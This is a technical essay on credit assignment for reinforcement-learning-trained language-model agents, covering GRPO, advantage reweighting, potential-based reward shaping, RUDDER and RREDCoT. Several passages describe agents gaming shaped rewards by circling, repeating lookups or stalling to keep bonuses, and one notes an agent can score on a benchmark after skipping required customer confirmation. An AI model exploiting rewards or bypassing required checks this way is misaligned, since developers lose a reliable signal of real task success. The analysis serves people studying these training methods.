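# When redistributing outcome rewards across steps changes which agent behaviors get reinforced

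## How one score at the end becomes credit for each step

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that went with high scores more likely. An agent works through a task in many steps, seeing the result of each before it chooses the next, and often gets a score only at the end. The training method then has to work out from that one score how much more or less likely to make each step. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is much older than language models but has become pressing with them, because a model that handles customer requests or repairs code may take dozens of steps, and a final "solved" or "not solved" doesn't show which ones mattered.

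Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard. The agent looks up the customer, retrieves the order, and writes the exchange into the shop's database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop for tasks like this, with 500 users, 1,000 orders, seven tools that change the database and eight that do not. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct exchange would have produced, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. (The original benchmark also checks whether the agent told the customer certain facts, which this example leaves out.) Its successor, τ²-bench, produces the correct database by replaying the right actions on a fresh copy of the shop, as *SpeechGym* (2026) describes.

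A score like this doesn't reflect the steps the agent took. *VICT* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the customer's first-choice keyboard is in the catalog but out of stock, so the correct exchange is for the second choice. An agent gets a zero whether it picks the unavailable model, misreads the customer's preference or forgets the second item on the list. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can also earn a 1 after breaking the shop's rules by making the correct change without asking the customer to confirm it.

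Later steps also depend on earlier ones. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked successful episodes in the retail shop and found that the final write always used order and product numbers that earlier lookups had returned. The agent needs those lookups to make the write, although only the write changes the database.

### The update in one line

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of it. Each decision in an episode is a step, or turn. For a tool-using language model, a step is one generated message or tool call. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the model's weights, and the state is the conversation so far, including tool results. The outcome reward is the score at the end, the return is the sum of all rewards in the episode, and the reward-to-go is the sum from a given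 step onward. The exchange task gives no reward before the end, so the reward-to-go at all three steps is 1 if the exchange was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Most training methods for language-model agents start from the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected return, θ is the model's weights, Gₜ is the reward-to-go from step t, and b is a baseline. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the weights for every step in proportion to Gₜ − b, making the action more likely if the rewards that followed exceeded the baseline and less likely if they fell short. This difference, which multiplies the gradient, is the step's credit.

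The baseline is the score one would have expected anyway. Subtracting it does not bias the update, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to one whatever the weights are, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the actions the policy might take. The average stays zero if ∇ log π is multiplied by any number that was settled before the agent chose, such as a baseline that depends only on the state. Rewards from earlier steps are also settled by then, so the formula can use the reward-to-go and drop the rest of the return. Both changes reduce the noise in the update without changing its average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns students against reading the baseline as a penalty or an extra reward.

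The natural baseline is V(s), the policy's average return from state s. If Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in that state, then the advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better a does than the agent's usual behavior there. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

Estimating V for every state normally takes a second network, a critic, often as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to do without one, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares their scores:

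Âᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the outcome reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token gets +1.73 in the successful attempt and −0.58 in the three failures. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. Because the advantage is meaningful only relative to the other attempts, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.

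*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls this equal sharing a credit assignment failure because the decisive step and the filler around it get identical credit. This is true of any single episode but not of the average update. The group mean estimates V for the starting state, which doesn't depend on any action taken later, so it is a valid baseline at every step. Including an episode's own score in the mean shrinks the average update slightly but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, is one of GRPO's known distortions. The paper also derives a bias that grows with every turn when a task gives rewards along the way. But the excess it identifies consists of past rewards and a difference between two state values, both fixed before the action, so this error in the advantage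 estimate adds noise to the update without biasing it.

Still, equal sharing is only one way to assign credit, and other ways produce the same average policy update. Suppose the agent's chance of a correct exchange is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 once it has looked up the customer and 0.7 once it has retrieved the order. In a successful episode, a baseline fixed at the starting value gives all three steps a credit of 0.7. A perfect critic gives the lookup 0.7, the retrieval 0.5 and the write 0.3. Over many episodes, both methods change the policy in the same way on average, but in this episode the fixed baseline gives the write more than twice as much credit as the critic does.

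### Moving the reward and moving the advantage

Equal sharing now has many alternatives. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed papers from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and counted 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training, plus 13 closely related works. Of the 56 methods, 31 deal with agents or with a mixture of agents and single-answer reasoning. Zhang acknowledges that deciding what to include took judgment, so the count is better read as a rough estimate.

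Shen and colleagues distinguish methods that change the reward signal from methods that change the advantage computed from it, and this distinction determines what one can prove. Reward redistribution replaces the outcome reward with rewards on intermediate steps, then computes returns, reward-to-go and advantages from them as usual. Advantage redistribution keeps the outcome reward, computes one advantage for the episode, and then divides or reweights that advantage across the steps.

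The rule "credit belongs to the step that changed the database" can have opposite effects when applied to rewards and to advantages. Applied to rewards, it puts the full 1 on the write, and the lookup loses nothing because its reward-to-go includes all later rewards. Applied to advantages, it gives the write the whole advantage and the lookup zero, so the lookup contributes nothing to the training update, even though the write would have been impossible without it. One of the schemes that Zhou and colleagues tested on the retail tasks applies the rule to advantages.

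More fundamentally, new rewards still define an objective, their expected sum, so one can ask which policy maximizes it. Some methods guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a number assigned to each state, has this guarantee. So does return-equivalent redistribution, because it leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. Updates that use reweighted advantages may not follow the gradient of any objective, and in that case one can instead study the direction in which they push the policy.

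Many methods instead add step scores to the outcome reward or replace it with them. DeepSeekMath includes a variant in which a learned model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. An episode's total reward then depends on the step scores and the number of steps.

### Three questions to keep apart

"Does this method distort training?" runs together three questions, and a method can pass one and fail another.

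One question is whether the new rewards change the optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return. If the exchange agent gets a reward of 0.1 for every successful lookup, with no cap, the optimal policy becomes looking up the same customer repeatedly until just enough turns remain to write the exchange. More data won't fix this, because that behavior maximizes the new rewards.

Another question is whether the expected update changes. It can point in a different direction even when the stated objective stays the same, and averaging over more episodes won't correct this. Baselines and reward-to-go leave the expected update unchanged, but some reweighted advantages change it, as the arithmetic further down shows.

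Finally, a finite sample can mislead. Suppose two actions in the same state lead to success 80 and 60 percent of the time, and a group of four episodes contains two of each. In about 15 percent of such groups the worse action has more successes, and in another 39 percent the two tie. When the worse action has more successes, an unbiased method will reinforce it, but later updates will correct the error on average if training goes on long enough.

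Finer credit does not remove this problem. *AdaStep* (2026) gives an example from a household simulation in which the agent must put a cooled pot on a stove. The example uses GiGPO, which supplements the episode's advantage with a comparison between actions taken from the same state. Four episodes contained the same cleaning action, and one of them succeeded because of correct later steps. GiGPO gave the cleaning action an advantage of 4.13 in that episode and −0.74 in each of the other three.

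How bad the noise gets depends on the task. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) observes that an episode's gradient sums thousands of token-level terms, most of them unrelated to the reward. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a turn routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns. For example, it may not matter whether the agent finds a customer by email address or by name and postcode. Under GRPO, a routine turn contributes nothing to the expected update, but it still gets the full advantage of each episode, which adds noise. A perfect critic would give it zero advantage every time. If ρ is the share of turns that do affect the return, the critic's edge over GRPO in signal-to-noise ratio grows as 1/√ρ, so cutting that share from 40 to 10 percent doubles the edge. In a toy environment where they could set ρ exactly, the formula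 accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation over a fiftyfold range.

That is a best case for the critic, since a real one makes errors, and Pernot and Retault find that the benefit stalls once those errors get large. It also suggests that the share of turns that matter is more important than the length of the task. Zhang's survey puts the loss of signal at roughly a hundredfold for a task of 100 turns, which seems to hold only if noise is measured by its variance. Pernot and Retault use the standard deviation instead. By their measure, spreading a fixed number of important turns across a task 100 times as long weakens the signal by a factor of ten, and a long task in which nearly every turn matters may lose little signal.

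Incidental habits can be reinforced in the same way. If the agent greets customers by name in only some episodes, with no effect on the exchange, the greeting gains nothing on average, because the policy's random choice in a given state is unrelated to what else happens. But in a small batch or a fixed set of stored episodes, the greeting may coincide with success. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that under idealized reweighting of stored episodes, a behavior gains weight according to its covariance with the episodes' weights, whether or not anyone rewarded it.

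### What a weight on the advantage does

Now let a method compute the usual advantage and multiply it at each step by a positive weight w. Averaged over the actions the policy might take in state s, the update there is

Σₐ w · (Q(s, a) − b) · ∇π(a | s)

If w depends only on the state, it factors out of the sum. It then changes the size of the update in that state but not its direction, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. A language model uses the same parameters in every state, so emphasizing some states more than others can still change how the model trades one state off against another, but it doesn't make an action overtake a better one in the same state.

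If w depends on the action, it stays inside the sum. The actions are then ranked by w(a) · (Q(s, a) − b), which may not give the same order as Q(s, a). The baseline also generally affects the gradient now. Its contribution was zero before because the ∇π terms sum to zero, but they generally don't once each has a different weight.

Suppose the agent has the order details. It can check that the replacement is in stock and then write the exchange, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, or write the exchange immediately, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the method gives the check a weight of 0.5 and the immediate write a weight of 1, their expected credits are 0.5 · (0.8 − b) and 0.6 − b. The check gets more credit when 0.4 − 0.5b > 0.6 − b, or b > 0.4.

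| Baseline | Credit for checking first | Credit for writing at once | Action the update favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.7 | +0.05 | −0.10 | checking first (correct) |
| b = 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.30 | writing at once (wrong) |

Without the weights, checking first would lead by 0.2 in both rows. In the second row both credits are positive, but probabilities have to add up to one, so the action with the smaller credit, which here is the better action, becomes less likely.

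Both baselines can arise in the same task. If the agent picks the two actions equally often, its average success from this state is 0.7, which is V(s), the baseline a critic is trained to estimate. With only two actions, V(s) always lies between their success rates, so one advantage is positive and the other negative, and no positive weight can change those signs. GRPO's baseline is the average over whole episodes from the start. If only three episodes in seven get as far as the right order and the others fail, that average is 0.3, and the weights favor writing at once over checking again. This reversal may correct itself, because the group mean rises as the agent gets better at the early steps, and above 0.4 the same weights favor checking again. But if the agent almost always writes at once by then, about two episodes in three must reach the order before the mean passes 0.4, and the sample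 may contain few checks to reinforce.

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same reversal in a different setting. They adjust the size of each update according to the action that produced it, and note that when two actions both have positive advantages, the adjustment can favor the worse one. Their remedy would be a multiplier that depends at most on the state, but they had not found one that worked. They report that the action-dependent version still performed well in their experiments.

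Language models are also trained with action-dependent weights. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the episode's advantage by a factor that is larger when the model was more certain of the tokens in a step. This certainty is measured on the text the model generated, so two actions in the same state can get different weights. The case in the table arises when the model is less certain of the better action. With a small model, the full method, which also adds a bonus for steps that lead to more certain next steps, raised success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, to 73.7 percent, from 65.6 percent with GRPO. With a larger model on a search benchmark, the weighting alone raised the average score to 63.7, from 62.0 with a variant of GRPO. So the weights can improve overall results, but these scores can't rule out that some better actions became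 less likely during training, because nobody compared the actions state by state.

Keeping the weights close to one also limits the damage. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, give the model hints drawn from successful attempts at the same task and measure how much more likely the hints make each of its own actions. Actions that the hints support get more credit when the attempt succeeds and less blame when it fails. The weights are positive, average one over the episode, and stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The method did 10.6 percent better than GRPO on average across nine combinations of model and benchmark.

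These constraints preserve the episode's average and the sign of every step's advantage but, as Yang and colleagues say, not the direction of the update. The protection they give depends on ε. In the example with b = 0.3, if the weights are the worst the bounds allow in both successes and failures, the expected credit is 0.50 − 0.62ε for checking first and 0.30 + 0.54ε for writing at once. Checking first, the better action, still gets more expected credit as long as ε is below about 0.17.

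## Shaping rewards that cancel out: the simulated bicycle

Long before language-model agents, researchers tried to help programs that got their reward late by adding rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The standard example of how this goes wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a program was meant to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal.

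Learning just to balance was slow. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article about that stage, describes an agent that observed the bicycle's lean and the angle of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn them and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

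A penalty for falling gives the agent no information about where to go, so for the second stage Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding toward the goal. At first they did not penalize riding away from it. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, and that their reward function favored this (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

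Suppose the agent earns 1 for every meter it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides 5 meters toward the goal and 5 meters back, it earns 5. If it also lost 1 for every meter it moved away, the same ride would earn 0. Under the first rule, riding in a circle with a radius of 20 meters earns about 40 per lap when the goal is far away, because the bicycle gets 40 meters closer on one half of the circle and moves back without penalty on the other. If reaching the goal earns another 100, a straight ride from 100 meters away earns 200, but riding 5 meters back and forth along the way adds 5 each time. The best policy is to circle until just enough time remains to reach the goal, much like the exchange agent that repeats its lookups.

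### The shaping theorem

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards are safe. Their formula includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which many learning methods multiply a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add this to the original reward:

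F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are then optimal with and without the extra rewards. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, the agent earns 5 for getting 5 meters closer and loses 5 for going back.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and then stops. The shaping rewards add up to

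Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to N − 1. The potential of each state in between appears twice, with a plus when the agent arrives and a minus when it leaves, both times multiplied by the same power of γ. Only the two ends remain. If the potential of the last state is zero, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so this lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of all policies stays the same, including the near-optimal ones, as Klassen points out.

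Potential-based shaping also preserves the original penalty for a detour. In Klassen's example, an agent walks along a line of states toward a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 1 for each step. If every step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back total 2 − 1 = +1, so the agent can gain reward forever by pacing back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, the step back gives −4 and the round trip totals −2, the same as before shaping.

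Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus is safe for every task. Without discounting, if a bonus can't be written as a difference of potentials, then two routes between the same two states earn different total bonuses. One can build a task in which the agent must choose between these routes, and in which the original reward favors the route with the smaller bonus by less than the difference in bonuses. The bonus then reverses the agent's choice. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a tiny reward for steps that every good policy takes anyway may leave the optimal policy unchanged, but one has to know the task to be sure.

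### Conditions that are easy to break

The potential has to be zero in the state where the episode ends. Otherwise the return still includes γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on the agent's actions. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent enters them from a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the second state's is larger whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last transition, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end.

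Any state in which an episode stops counts as final, including one where the agent runs out of time. The exchange agent from before has a 0.3 chance of success at the start, 0.5 after finding the customer and 0.7 after retrieving the order. With these chances as potentials, the first two shaping rewards are +0.2 each, and the last has to be −0.7, whether the exchange turns out right or wrong. If a developer leaves out the last one because it looks like a penalty for finishing, an agent that stalls after retrieving the order until it runs out of turns keeps the 0.4 it has collected.

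*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) notes that the γ in the formula also has to match the one in the learning method. If the learner discounts by 0.99 per step but the shaping formula leaves γ out, riding 5 meters toward the goal in one step and back in the next earns 5 − 0.99 · 5 = 0.05 more than keeping the same distance. The opposite mistake can be worse. If the formula uses 0.99 and the learner doesn't discount, a bicycle that circles the goal at a constant distance of 100 meters earns 0.99 · (−100) + 100 = +1 every step.

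Devlin and Kudenko proved that potentials can keep changing throughout training, which is useful if a model learns them as it goes. Earlier proofs had assumed fixed potentials, and some researchers thought that the potentials had to settle before the agent could. The proof requires the formula to use each state's potential at the time of the visit, so that the number added when the agent arrives is also the number subtracted when it leaves. If a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent arrives and an update raises it to 0.6 before the agent leaves, subtracting 0.6 leaves an extra −0.1 in the return. The same problem arises when a language model scores conversations, since it may give the same conversation two different scores. Training should store one score per visit and use it both times.

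Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to translate any extra reward into potentials that change over time, which would have made every bonus safe. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues later reported a flaw in the method.

### The potential as a baseline

The same cancellation works from any step onward. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping changes the reward-to-go at step t from Gₜ to

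Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

This has the form Gₜ − b(sₜ) from the policy gradient, so the potential acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. If the potential equals the policy's average return from each state, as the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 do in the exchange task, every step gets the credit that a perfect critic would give it.

Shaping adds less if the training method already has a critic. Shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), so a critic that learns from the shaped rewards will estimate V(s) − Φ(s). Subtracting this estimate from the shaped return, Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), gives Gₜ − V(sₜ), the same advantage as without shaping. The potential then matters mainly while the critic is still inaccurate.

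With GRPO, shaping may have no effect at all. Suppose the method adds up all the rewards in each episode and compares the totals within a group. The attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping lowers every total by the same Φ(s₀). If one of four attempts succeeds and Φ(s₀) is 0.3, the totals change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The mean drops by 0.3 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are still +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

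This also means that potential-based shaping can't help such a method learn from a group in which every attempt fails. If the extra rewards rank the failures, they haven't fully canceled, perhaps because the final potential isn't zero, and the theorem no longer applies. To benefit from a proper potential, the method has to compute credit step by step from the reward-to-go. How a method sums and normalizes its rewards therefore matters for two ideas in later sections: rewarding search agents for increases in the likelihood of the right answer, and the Delta correction, which replaces step scores with the differences between them.

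### Same optimum, different training path

The theorem is about which policy is best, but a training run may take a long time to find that policy or never find it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners that keep an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. One gets shaping rewards, and the other gets none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experience, both make the same updates, and under many common rules for choosing actions they behave identically. Shaping with a fixed potential therefore amounts to starting the same learning problem with different estimates. If the potential is high in useful states, the agent explores them sooner, but if it is high in useless ones, the agent may waste a lot of time there.

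In policy-gradient training without a good critic, a bad potential adds noise. In a state from which the exchange succeeds about half the time, a potential of 0.5 gives the agent's action a credit of +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. A potential of −20 gives it +21 after a success and +20 after a failure. The average update is the same, but in a small batch the potential of −20 strongly reinforces whatever actions the agent happened to take. A potential therefore passes the first two of the three questions about distortion but can still do badly on the third.

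### Rewards from language models

Writing a potential used to require someone who understood the task well. Language models can now write one, and because the theorem holds for any potential, mistakes in the potential should affect only how fast the agent learns.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms that open windows, press buttons and operate a kitchen. They showed a small vision-language model pairs of images, asked which was closer to the goal, and trained a potential on its answers. The model was right only 48 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the task, while always picking the same image would be right about 50 percent of the time. Even so, the agents learned faster than without shaping in all five tasks of the main comparison. In two further tasks, where the answers were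 no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly.

Müller and Kudenko also trained agents with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score itself as the reward in tasks that have none of their own. To make the comparison fair, they added the task's reward to that score. The combination worked about as well as shaping in two of the five tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. In another test, they replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set. When all of the program's answers were wrong, the agents tended to start out worse than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. The researchers suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the agents explore more.

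They also kept all potentials below 0.9, less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The theorem doesn't require this, but if the potential just before the goal were 5, the step that completes the task would earn 1 − 5 = −4, and an agent early in training might learn to avoid it.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to split a task into subgoals and to score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one. The potential is this score times a constant. They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy, and they check this in an environment with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy stayed the same under four sets of potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward.

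However, their proof assumes that episodes never end, and their check appears to keep the final state's potential rather than set it to zero. They report that a potential of 1 everywhere lowers the best return from 0.90 to 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. With a final potential of zero, it would have been −0.1. None of their four sets of potentials revealed the problem, but a final potential of −20 and zeros elsewhere would. Reaching the end would then return 0.9 − 16.2 = −15.3, which is worse than the −1 from staying at the start forever.

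Changing subgoals also stops the shaping terms from cancelling. The formula scores the old state and the new state against the same subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the new state scores near 1 for it, but the next step subtracts that state's score for the next subgoal, which may be near 0. This leaves about c in the return, in effect a bonus for each completed subgoal. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would make the terms cancel again. The small training trial could not have revealed this problem, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off to save computation, and no agent got past its first subgoal.

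Other researchers let the language model write any reward and accept that this may change the optimal behavior. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as Python code for small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without extra rewards, agents succeeded in 2.3 percent of episodes at the end of training. With rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt, the average was 58.3 percent, but results varied widely from run to run. One reward function gave +0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5 percent of the time. Training used a discount of 0.99, so an endless run of forward steps was worth up to 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1.

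Wang and colleagues then added short trial runs, after which the model saw the results and warnings about common mistakes and could revise its code. This raised success in the same grid world to 97.6 percent. One of the automatic warnings appears when rewards are high but success is low, the pattern that circling produces. It also seems to cause false alarms. Removing it in a different grid world raised success from 71 to 100 percent, though each condition had only three runs. When the first attempt got the same instructions as the revisions, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from revising.

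Many of these rewards are bonuses for reaching a milestone, such as picking up the key. If the agent can earn the bonus only once, it has no reason to go in circles, but the bonus can still change which policy is best. Suppose the exchange agent succeeds 80 percent of the time if it goes straight to the order, and 75 percent of the time if it first reads the customer's whole order history, which sometimes leads it to the wrong item. A one-time bonus of 0.1 for reading the history raises the expected reward of the worse approach from 0.75 to 0.85, above the 0.80 for going straight to the order. Repeated bonuses are more dangerous because the agent can collect them for as long as the episode lasts, so they also favor longer episodes.

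Both kinds of bonus can be made safe if training later subtracts them. With γ = 1, the potential is the total bonus the agent has collected so far, and training subtracts that total when the episode ends, whether or not the agent succeeded. Reading the order history then adds 0.1 that is later subtracted, so going straight to the order is the better policy again. An agent that walks in circles also ends with no net bonus.

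## Redistributing the return: RUDDER and its use on language models

Potential-based shaping leaves the late reward in place and adds other rewards that cancel out. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving the late reward itself. Its method learns to predict an episode's final score and rewards each step for the change in that prediction.

The predictions come from an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It trains on completed episodes and learns to estimate the final score after every step. Let gₜ be its estimate after the agent's action at step t, with g₀ = 0 before the first action. RUDDER replaces the outcome reward R with

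reward for step t = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

final correction = R − g_T

where T is the last step. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 after the exchange agent looks up the customer, 0.7 after it retrieves the order and 0.9 after it writes the exchange. The three steps earn 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. If the exchange was right, the correction is 0.1 and the total is 1. If it was wrong, the correction is −0.9 and the total is 0. The total always equals the real score, however bad the predictions were.

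A network that sees the full state at the end may learn to ignore the steps that led there. In the shop, the finished database already shows whether the exchange was right, so the lookup might get no credit. RUDDER therefore gives the network the changes between steps. In video games, the input is the difference between consecutive frames, along with the current frame. The LSTM's memory also reduces errors in the redistributed rewards. A network without memory has to estimate the score from scratch at every step, and each error becomes a reward or penalty for the agent's latest action. Successive LSTM estimates draw on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and mostly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the next.

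### Why the best policies stay the same

Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The proof that they share their optimal policies is short. A policy's expected return is

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ. Redistribution doesn't change how the environment responds or how the policy chooses, so P(τ | π) stays the same. The new rewards in each trajectory add up to R(τ), so the return stays the same too. J(π) therefore has the same value as before for every policy, and the policies that maximize it are the same.

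The proof requires only that the total reward stay the same, so it allows any division among the steps, even a poor one. It also assumes no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 at the start, and moving it to the first step would raise its value to 1. An agent could then gain by choosing actions that make the reward arrive earlier.

### The optimal redistribution

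Some divisions make learning much easier than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any action, the rewards still to come add up to zero on average. They prove that this is equivalent to the following condition, in which Q is the action value under the original reward:

E[reward for step t | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If every reward is such a difference, the rewards after step t add up to the final score minus Q(sₜ, aₜ). Q(sₜ, aₜ) is by definition the average final score after that action, so this sum is zero on average. Conversely, if the rewards after every step t add up to zero on average, the rewards up to that step must add up to Q(sₜ, aₜ), so each reward must be the difference between two successive values.

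With an optimal redistribution, the agent can learn from the immediate reward alone. The average immediate reward for an action equals its original Q value minus a number that depends only on the state, so the action with the highest Q value in each state also has the highest average immediate reward. However, the Q values depend on the policy, so the network has to learn new predictions as the agent improves.

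This shortcut can fail when the predictions are wrong, even if the redistribution is return-equivalent. Leaving the whole reward at the end is also return-equivalent, but an agent that learned only from immediate rewards would then get nothing for looking up the customer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that even a non-optimal redistribution ensures correct learning, but this requires a method that also counts later rewards. Some of their variants do this by estimating the expected future reward and adding it back.

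The researchers tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by adding it to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method with a critic. Learning was faster with RUDDER in 32 games and with PPO alone in 20. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and with PPO alone in 23. The gains were larger in four games the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In *Bowling*, one of the four, the redistributed rewards went to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. The researchers warn that training the LSTM takes extra time, that it has difficulty with very long sequences, and that redistribution can create misleading rewards.

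### What reward-to-go leaves out

Let Cₜ be the total reward that went to the steps before t, which the reward-to-go drops. Since all the rewards add up to R, the reward-to-go at step t is

R − Cₜ

Dropping Cₜ is harmless if Cₜ doesn't depend on the action at step t or on anything the agent does later, because it then acts as a baseline. RUDDER's prediction differences meet this condition because Cₜ is gₜ₋₁, the prediction made before the action. Even a bad prediction therefore adds only noise. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if the expected reward for each step depends only on what has happened up to that step.

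A method that waits for the final score and then divides it among the steps generally isn't causal. Suppose every episode has four steps and each gets R/4. The rewards-to-go are then R, 0.75R, 0.5R and 0.25R. The last action affects the whole of R, but its update counts only a quarter of that effect because the rest of R was assigned to earlier steps.

When episode length is fixed, these weights depend only on the step number, so they slow learning at later steps but leave the actions in each state correctly ranked. This no longer holds when the agent controls the length. If an episode has L steps and each step gets R/L, the weight at step t is (L − t + 1)/L, which is larger in longer episodes.

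Suppose the exchange agent has taken two steps. It can write the exchange immediately and finish in three steps, with an 80 percent chance of success, or reread the order history and finish in four, with a 75 percent chance. At step 3, the expected reward-to-go is 0.8 · 1/3 = 0.27 for writing and 0.75 · 2/4 = 0.375 for rereading, so training favors the longer and less reliable option. If failures score −1 instead of 0, an agent that usually fails learns to prefer the shorter option. With a 30 percent chance of success either way, the average score is −0.4, and the expected reward-to-go is −0.13 for finishing in three steps and −0.2 for finishing in four.

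The rewards add up to R in all of these episodes, so the redistribution is return-equivalent and doesn't change the optimal policy for the total return. It does change the expected update, and more data won't correct this bias. Giving every step the full return R would remove the bias, but the redistribution would then have no effect.

### RREDCoT: using the model's own predictions

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. It uses the language model's own probabilities, rather than a trained LSTM, to estimate how much each part of the reasoning helped.

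The method first splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighboring pieces with the lowest combined entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens, until it reaches a chosen number of segments. At each segment boundary, it computes the model's probability of producing a reference answer and its probability of producing a reference solution, given the reasoning so far. A segment's raw score is the change in these probabilities across the segment. The method then normalizes the scores into weights.

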